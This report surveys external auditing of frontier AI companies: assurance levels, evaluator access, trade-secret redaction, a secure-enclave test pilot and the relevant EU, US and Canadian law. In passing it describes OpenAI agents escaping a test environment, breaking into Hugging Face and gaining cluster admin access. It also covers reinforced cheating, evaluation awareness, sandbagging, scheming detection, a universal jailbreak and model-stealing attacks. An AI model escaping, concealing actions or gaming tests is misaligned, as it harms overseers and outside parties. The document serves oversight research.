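In all of these experiments, the auditor is assumed to have the right model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit can be correct about the model it examined and still mislead people about the company. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

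- An auditor may examine the best-behaved model. A frontier developer also has research versions, special versions for large customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.
- The product may change after the audit. A developer can keep the same model but give it a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' questions to a different model.
- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm as part of an agent that takes many small steps, each of which looks innocent.
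- The company may protect its product well and its secrets badly. If thieves can steal the parameters, the safeguards around the public service no longer matter.

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. Few audits can cover all of that, so they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far an audit's conclusions reach. The costs below are their own rough estimates, and the readiness dates are as of January 2026.

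| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, chain of thought, output probabilities, filters on or off; the company's written statements | Private tests for dangerous abilities; some attempts to break safeguards; a few interviews | Achievable, with pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more; about $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training data and logs; full safety documents; staff in several departments | Repeat some of the company's tests; look for sandbagging; check that customers get the audited model | Early to mid-2026 |
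| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; records of all computing; internal safety messages | Monitor continuously; review major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, with tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Several independent teams; tests of the hardware itself; rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

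The levels differ most in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value and can report, for example, that three weeks of testing found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence and can catch sloppiness or cherry-picked test results, but still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. An audit would detect most deliberate concealment only at AAL-3 and above. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company has large resources and a strong wish to cheat, as an arms-control treaty might require. A favourable AAL-1 report gives an investor evidence against obvious faults in one product, but very little against fraud.

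Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, and they count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

Their date for AAL-2 has now passed, and one prominent investigation since then had far less access. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR conducted the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. This was an incident inquiry, not a general audit, but the higher levels are designed to prevent a company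 from controlling the scope in this way.

Charnock and colleagues offer a narrower scheme for tests of dangerous abilities, with three access levels that they match to the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI. They treat model access, information about the model and time as separate things to negotiate. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a clearly more capable model, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the result. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, also wants the depth of outside assessment to vary with the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. But it says developers "may" engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to be informative, so the company being assessed makes that judgement.

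### Apollo's proposals and the evidence for them

Apollo Research makes the strongest demand for white-box access, because models may recognize when they are being tested (evaluation awareness). Apollo wants evaluators to assume that this awareness affects every black-box result. It asks for at least the raw chain of thought, intermediate activations, permission to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer can steer its model to treat a test as real use, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

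Apollo also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators do not need it. This is probably the most practical of Apollo's demands, because it avoids an argument about the ideal level of access, and a developer cannot easily call a technique useless after citing its results in a system card. However, a developer could reduce the access it must give outsiders by testing less thoroughly itself.

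The assumption behind the demand for white-box access is slightly too strong. The small experiment with Fable 5.2 measured an effect of evaluation awareness through prompts alone. But a black-box auditor cannot remove the model's own suspicion that it is being tested.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that even full access to a finished model may come too late to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. A finished model could hide its scheming if it schemed only when it was unlikely to be caught and nobody could follow its reasoning. But an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, might have hidden it less well. Apollo therefore proposes that outsiders assess the training run, in three tiers.

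Checkpoint evaluations need the least access. Outside evaluators test saved copies of a model for signs that it seeks power or behaves well only to get through training. In the simplest version, evaluators send their tests to the developer, who runs them and returns the transcripts. Querying the checkpoints directly is better because evaluators can then follow up on what they find.

Data inspections cover the material used to train the model, including example answers, practice tasks and the rules for rewarding attempts at those tasks. If a checkpoint schemes in a test, the evaluator needs the training records to find out whether training ever rewarded it for scheming. To limit how much the developer reveals, the evaluator could start with an old training run, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

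In a process review, the developer hands over a record of what went wrong during training and how it responded. Suppose its staff notice alarming passages in a model's chain of thought and add training examples with nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be harmless, but doing it every time may train the model to write reassuring text, and nobody who sees only the final model would know. Apollo admits that there is no agreed standard for how much of this is acceptable.

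These assessments could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release, and Apollo thinks developers could start running outsiders' tests on checkpoints immediately. But Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that no one has yet seen scheming emerge outside experiments. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the demand for them.

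Diminishing returns weaken only part of Apollo's case. For familiar lies, seeing one hidden layer helped a great deal and seeing the rest hardly helped, so a developer could reasonably offer a few layers first and require the auditor to justify a request for more. For unfamiliar lies, which are closer to what worries Apollo, no amount of activation data gave good results. The AuditBench agent also did best without activations.

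There is less evidence for the other items on Apollo's list, but it is more encouraging. Fine-tuning brought out the full abilities of both sandbagging models after prompts and probes had failed. A team with access to both the weights and the training data found the objective that the API-only team missed. An auditor who cannot get all of this access should probably ask for permission to fine-tune and for samples of the training data before asking for every layer of activations.

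## What may a company keep from auditors and the public?

An auditor may ask to fine-tune a frontier model or sample its training data, but developers guard this access closely. Companies have four main grounds for refusing: rivals could copy their work, thieves could take the model, the records may contain personal data, and some findings would help people misuse the model. There is evidence for all four, but most of it supports keeping information from the public, and much less supports keeping the same information from an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement.

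### What an explanation gives away

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A single explanation can expose one. If an auditor could work out the parameters of the lender's original formula from a single counterfactual, so could a rival. Because that counterfactual lies exactly on the line between approval and refusal, a rival who knew that the model was linear could also work out the cut-off, and so copy every decision from one sufficiently precise refusal letter.

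A company that explains a neural network with gradients leaks the model in a similar way. Suppose the lender adds a hidden unit to its formula that subtracts a further point for every $10,000 by which debt exceeds income. An applicant with more income than debt gets the gradient (2, −3, −4), the original parameters, and one with more debt than income gets (3, −4, −4). The difference, (1, −1, 0), is the effect of the hidden unit. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm based on this idea that provably recovers a network with one hidden layer. The number of queries it needs depends on the number of hidden units, not the number of inputs. In the paper's experiments, an attacker with gradients needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than one with only predictions.

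Attackers can recover less of a large language model, but still part of it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. That layer turns h activations into one number for each possible token, so the outputs vary in only h independent directions, however many an attacker collects. Counting those directions reveals h, the model's width, which OpenAI had kept secret. The attack used output probabilities, which grey-box access ordinarily includes, and it does not recover the other layers. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

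Explanations can also expose the people in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a particular person was in a model's training data. Gradient-based explanations helped the attacker because they tend to look different for cases the model was trained on. Explanations that present real training cases were worse, since an attacker could collect them and rebuild much of the dataset. Minorities and outliers were at greater risk. A bank that justifies a loan decision by showing similar past applicants reveals other customers' records unless it alters them first.

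These attacks need exact explanations, many queries or both. A letter that gives Ben two reasons with rounded values reveals very little. The lender could reasonably send him that letter and give the precise values to an auditor. The auditor has no credit business of its own and would be liable for leaking them.

### Theft and misuse

Sharing confidential information with an outside evaluator gives thieves another place to steal it. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for sending queries to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Evaluators also try to limit what their own staff could leak.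 METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

So the fear of theft is realistic, although the attackers are known to have taken only paid access to models that anyone could use. That fear justifies keeping the parameters on the developer's own machines, but not refusing the auditor access to them, since the auditor can run calculations there without taking a copy.

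Preventing misuse is the easiest reason for withholding information to accept, because a company can usually report a finding without the dangerous details. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) mentions that testers from the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a single attack pattern that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. It worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests that OpenAI supplied. Publishing the pattern would have let any reader use it. Investors need to know that such an attack existed, how much effort it took to find and whether the company has fixed it, all of which the company can explain without releasing the text of the attack.

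Trade secrets are harder to separate from findings. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, and in none of the samples from a comparison condition. Developers guard this reasoning text as intellectual property, but without it the result would have looked more reassuring than it was.

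### A trade secret against a person's right to reasons

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice weighed secrecy against explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's finances as too weak. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached that rating, but the agency invoked its trade secrets. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

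The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Sending the algorithm or describing every step would not be enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. Saying how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough.

The Court ruled that a company may not decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. National law may not settle the matter in advance, as Austrian law had by generally denying access whenever it would endanger a business secret. Idaho's legislators also set a general rule, but in favor of disclosure, when they barred trade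 secret claims for tools that assess defendants awaiting trial.

The suggestion about different data amounts to a counterfactual. A counterfactual can be true and still leave out a factor, as Ben's left out his postcode. A judge with access to the whole model could notice the omission, so the procedure is more valuable than the example.

The right belongs to individuals affected by certain automated decisions, so auditors and investors cannot rely on it. Agreements between frontier developers and their evaluators also lack the Court's arrangement, in which a neutral party sees the secret and rules on it. Under these agreements, the company decides what counts as secret, and the evaluator has to negotiate.

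### Who decides what an evaluator publishes?

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that when METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, it worked entirely under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. By October 2025, it could comment publicly on a company's redactions. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged the redactions justified on balance. Early the next year, several companies agreed to take part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) with no right to approve the industry-wide text.

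In September 2026, the companies promised to go further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and proposed verifying it with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to that of its staff. Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

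Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei's promise let Anthropic redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that reserving such a right in a first proposal gives up on safety. The law professor Lilian Edwards expects redaction to be a political and commercial question. Their worry is reasonable, because "proprietary" could cover almost anything a company knows about its own model.

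On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, answered with an open letter. Dozens of people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- Evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors.
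- They should be able to go directly to the board and other governing bodies.
- They should be free to publish their results, and safe from retaliation when they do.
- Each company should admit several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

Private negotiations were going less smoothly. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. The companies also worried that embedded staff would carry secrets to competitors. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder to compare companies, as METR had just done in its industry-wide report.

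The anonymous sources dated the demand for strict control to at least 5 October, and one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its work. It said evaluators it already knows decide their own methods, findings and publications, but it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied that it wanted a veto over entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details and lets evaluators say when the cuts are large.

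Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, because a right to approve a report is editorial control, even if it is meant to be temporary. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. If Faculty counts as a new firm, this right lets Anthropic hold back Faculty's reports.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR staff "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Evaluators would instead see this information and share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public.

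METR's first results under this kind of access, published on 5 November, show how much evidence a company can withhold from readers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held some fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

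METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had cut material and whether the cuts mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

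*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what a private version can contain. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but still thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Although the public statement was not false, it sounded more certain than Anthropic was, and outsiders could not have known this without an evaluator who had read both versions.

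In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that companies do not yet make claims about the risk of losing control of AI that are precise enough to verify, so evaluators should produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can, not just their conclusions (Cotra, 2026). Readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but would no longer have to trust their judgement. Publishing the evidence would also make it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and developers could learn safety methods from their competitors.

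That last benefit is close to what Anthropic says it wants to prevent. The conflict is smaller than it looks for evidence about safeguards, such as how well a monitor catches bad behaviour, since rivals who copied the safeguards would mostly become safer. Evidence about the speed of progress creates a real conflict, because the training and computing data that would convince a sceptic might also help a competitor work out what to do next. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

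### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks coordinated an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is unusually open about the terms of their investigation, so it is a useful case for examining what "independent" meant in practice.

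The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, their instructions, the order of events, their reasoning, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, how training had produced the behaviour, how far the breach extended, and whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry and planned repairs were adequate.

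OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search, some of them overlapping with the first set. To check this sample, the investigators took 100 random messages between agents and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor who must rely on records chosen by the company can often run a similar test.

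After the six days, the investigators still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, only request data. They could not use the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. There was far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

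OpenAI also used its right to redact. Wijk and colleagues quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 of them in the public report. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. They state that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

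The agreed scope therefore kept more from the public than the redactions did. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* points out that OpenAI's own report, published the same day, described complex cheating becoming more frequent during a training run behind the responsible model, and acknowledged that training had then reinforced it. This is probably the most important finding about the incident for anyone judging whether it could happen again, and the public has only OpenAI's word for it because the outside investigators had agreed not to examine it. The agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster the following week. The newsletter Platformer notes that what happened after that is unknown, since the investigation did not cover it and OpenAI has written little about it.

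The report is still reliable on the topics it covers. It contains good evidence about how the agents collaborated, but almost none that a lender or insurer could use to assess OpenAI's controls. Evaluators should state excluded topics as prominently as their findings, and this report does list them.

### Testing a model that neither side can fully see

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If they send them to a developer's public service, the developer can read them and, deliberately or not, train the next model on them. The developer could instead give evaluators the model's parameters, but this almost never happens. A pilot published in August 2026 tried to protect both sides' secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. AVERI was founded by Miles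 Brundage, who also led the proposal for AI Assurance Levels. MINT Research describes the method, which works roughly as follows.

1. Google sets up a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read.
2. Each side submits the code it wants to run there. Because some of that code is itself secret, they divide it into small pieces and hide the sensitive ones. A hidden piece may call only functions on an approved list, none of which can reach the network, so AVERI can accept code it cannot read without fearing that it will send the questions to Google.
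3. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code the enclave has loaded. Both sides check it and approve the run.
4. The encrypted questions and the model's parameters enter the enclave, and the model answers.
5. The results go only to the recipients that the parties named in advance. In this case AVERI alone decrypted the answers and graded them.

| | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
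| Test questions | Hidden | Visible |
| Model's parameters | Visible | Hidden |
| Google's code for running the model | Visible | Partly hidden |
| Model's individual answers | Hidden | Visible |
| Results | Confidential summary from AVERI | Full |

The pilot did not quite achieve this design. Rewriting Google's software to use only openly available components was too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted some proprietary code that it could neither inspect nor restrict to the approved list. Nobody outside Google can rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published version, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google in several ways, though much less than if it had sent Google the questions.

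AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few small-scale figures. The partners published only the method, not a safety score, probably because they regarded the pilot as a trial of the technique. Encryption can hide the test questions and the model's parameters, but the parties still have to agree on who learns the result. Investors can learn from the pilot that such tests are feasible, but not how safe the model is.

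The chipmaker Nvidia puts the computing overhead at under 5%, and most of the pilot's cost came from legal agreements and code review. The model was small enough to run on one graphics processor, but larger models will need enclaves that span many machines. The evaluator also sees only questions and answers, so the pilot would not have revealed a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. Nor does it prove that customers get the same model. Within those limits, the pilot removes the common excuse that a confidential test must expose either the developer's model or the evaluator's questions.

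### Who pays, and who chooses

Stan links to an earlier story in the same publication, which reported that Anthropic pays Faculty to evaluate it and that Anthropic said the arrangement should not work this way. Anthropic's criteria for independence include that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess.

Other evaluators refuse such payments. METR is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. Its free use of OpenAI's models was worth roughly $400,000 over six days. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the Gemini evaluation and turns down cash from frontier developers and their executives, but accepts credits from several developers, including Google DeepMind. Credits spent on the investigation are less of a temptation than a fee, since the evaluator cannot pay salaries with them. They would become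 a problem if an evaluator's other research depended on them.

Money may be the smaller part of the problem. Wijk and colleagues took none from OpenAI, and they stand by their conclusions. But they knew that a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they disclose that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be tactful, whoever pays its staff. Embedding auditors in the company adds social pressure. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk, a badge and Friday drinks with the staff find it harder to criticise people who have almost become their friends, and Edwards called the set-up a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating the auditors might help, but a team that moves on too quickly will not understand the systems it assesses.

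Anthropic and OpenAI also currently choose their evaluators, which lets a company avoid a critic without having to censor one. Brundage has suggested funding audits from a pool that the whole industry pays into, under a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". He cited financial auditing as a warning about auditors coming to depend on their clients' money. The rule would stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it would not have changed the terms at OpenAI, where the pressure came from control over access. The auditor would also need a guaranteed right to return and a say in which questions to ask.

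## What must a company document, publish and have audited?

Anthropic and OpenAI still decide what access outside evaluators get. Legislators have started to set minimum requirements, and from 2028 Illinois will make the largest developers hire an auditor every year. Most of these rules concern documents. A few entitle people to reasons for individual decisions, but none routinely requires a company to explain what happens inside its model.

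### Documents that companies publish voluntarily

Researchers designed the standard documents before any law required them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Timnit Gebru and colleagues, 2018) proposed a datasheet for datasets modelled on those that come with electronic components. In it, a dataset's creators answer a list of questions: why they created it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses it suits, and who maintains it. A datasheet for the lender's loan records would have to mention that the records lack repayment data on refused applicants.

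*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) introduced the model card, a page or two giving a model's intended uses, training and test data, performance and known limits. Most usefully, it reports results for separate groups and for combinations of groups. If the lender's card gave approval rates by postcode alone, it would show 20% inside the favoured postcode and 10% outside. Splitting applicants by income as well would show that the lender approves every high earner inside the postcode but only half of those outside. Readers would then have good reason to suspect the postcode rule, even though the card doesn't explain how the model works.

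System cards, in which frontier developers report on tests, risks and safeguards, are longer and less standardised, and some run to hundreds of pages. Each developer chooses its own tests and units, so the results are hard to compare, even between models from the same company. Anthropic, for example, has counted signs of evaluation awareness per turn for one model and per transcript for another.

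The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies, so the fall may not entirely reflect declining openness. The index measures only whether a company discloses something, so a high score is not evidence that its models are safe.

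Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, published draft recommendations in 2026 to help companies decide which AI impacts, risks and opportunities to disclose in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) explain the thinking behind such reporting. Wallace works for the Partnership, which is also a client of Allison-Hope, so their account is not independent.

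Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that a company should first decide who will read a report and what decision it will inform. Some readers care about the model, some about the product built on it and some about the company. Benchmark scores may help researchers but are unlikely to mean much to investors, who would learn more from knowing where the risks are concentrated and which executive is responsible for them. They also want AI companies to adopt habits from financial reporting, such as a regular schedule and methods that stay the same from year to year. That would fix a weakness of system cards. Keeping methods the same is harder than in accounting, though, because last year's test may be too easy for this year's model. A developer could run the old test alongside the new one for at least one release.

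### Reasons for a refused loan

US credit law gives Ben the clearest right to an explanation. Under Regulation B, the lender must notify him of its decision within 30 days of receiving his completed application. If it refuses him, the notice must either give the specific main reasons or tell him he can ask for them.

The official commentary allows the lender some freedom in choosing these reasons. The lender may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with those who only just passed. The commentary assumes that each factor has its own score, which is not true of the lender's model, but both methods can be adapted to Ben's case.

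Under the first method, the lender could replace Ben's address with that of every other applicant in turn. Half of them live in the favoured postcode, and an address there would raise his score by 0.3, so the average gain is 0.15. Replacing his debt in the same way gives an average gain of 0.05, so his address is the main reason for the refusal. Under the second method, the lender compares Ben with the applicants who score 0.70, just above the pass mark of 0.65. Like Ben, they have high incomes and live outside the postcode, and they differ from him only in having low debt. The notice would then give debt as the only reason.

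Under the commentary, a lender also may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but the two methods produce different principal reasons. Whether Ben finds out about the postcode therefore depends on the choice of reference point, the problem that Sarpong and Commey described. A supervisor who reviews refusal letters should ask which comparison group the lender used.

Even an honest notice can be brief, because the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The single word "address" might be enough. The commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

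### Model-risk rules for banks

Bank supervisors want evidence about the whole model. The revised US guidance of April 2026, like the guidance it replaced, is not a regulation. It is addressed to banks and their examiners, and neither Ben nor a shareholder can use it to demand a document.

Canada's equivalent, Guideline E-23, takes effect on 1 May 2027. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises Canadian banks and insurers, expects each institution to keep an inventory of its models, rate the risk of each model, have people independent of the developers review it, and monitor it in use. Riskier models should get closer scrutiny. E-23 covers AI and machine learning and, unlike the American guidance, makes no exception for generative models, so a Canadian bank would have to manage the risk of a language model it bought as well as that of its own credit formula.

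Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, describes the task as proving to regulators how AI makes decisions. A bank can show exactly how a short formula makes a decision, but for a purchased language model it will probably have to rely on tests, limits on use and whatever the developer discloses, because it has no access to the model's internals.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

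If the lender operated in the EU, the AI Act would eventually require much more paperwork. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists credit scoring and hiring tools among the high-risk uses in Annex III. The company that develops a high-risk system is its provider and the company that uses it is its deployer, so a lender that builds its own scoring model is both.

The provider must write technical documentation before it puts the system on the market. The documentation covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, the training data, and signed test reports. The Act mentions datasheets as a way of describing the data. The provider must keep the file for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but need not publish it. Under the 2026 amendments, companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited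 turnover or assets can use a simplified template, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The instructions for use that deployers receive must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. They must also include, "where applicable", information that helps the deployer explain the system's output. A lender that bought its model could use this clause to ask for a method of producing reasons, but the vendor could cite the words "where applicable" and argue that none is available.

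Most of this requires no outside check. The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration. Only some other high-risk systems need assessment by an approved outside body.

These obligations were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law published on 24 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and missing guidance.

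Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are also exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that put its model into service in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design could stay outside the rules indefinitely. This gives lenders a reason to keep an old model when a better one is available.

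### The EU right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system listed in Annex III contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Ben would therefore ask the lender, even if a vendor had built the model. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an anonymous guide for deployers, notes that the right applies even when a human made the final decision. The existing right under data protection law, which the EU Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, covers only solely automated decisions.

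It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The guide, written before the amendments, gives 2 August 2026. That date formally stands, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But Article 86 depends on the rules that classify a system as high-risk, which are in the postponed sections. The exemption for older systems also refers to the whole regulation, so it seems to cover Article 86 too. On this reading, someone refused credit today can't yet rely on the article, and neither could someone refused in 2028 on the basis of an unchanged older model. A court may read the text differently, but until one does, applicants in the EU have a stronger claim under data protection law.

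### General-purpose models in the EU

The rules for general-purpose models were not postponed. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and models released before then must comply by 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the original Article 113 of the *EU AI Act*, the article on fines for developers of these models took effect on 2 August 2026.

Each developer has to produce three kinds of document for three audiences:

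- The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request technical documentation. It includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process, data and computing power.
- Companies that build products on the model must get enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

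The public summary partly fills one of the largest gaps that the transparency index found. But it is much less detailed than a datasheet, and an outsider could not use it to trace a fault such as Opus 4.6 answering English prompts in Russian.

The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these developers one way to show that they comply.

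The Code calls on signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and to give them "appropriate" access, information and time. As Charnock and colleagues point out, the Code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice. It can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The researchers match access levels to these three standards, but this is their own interpretation, so an evaluator cannot cite the Code as a promise of white-box access. Since black-box access has been the usual arrangement, a developer could argue that it is best practice.

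The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot. With some exceptions, only the Office supervises these systems. The text on EUR-Lex allows it to order a company "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". It may also enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint independent auditors to help. A company that obstructs an inspection risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

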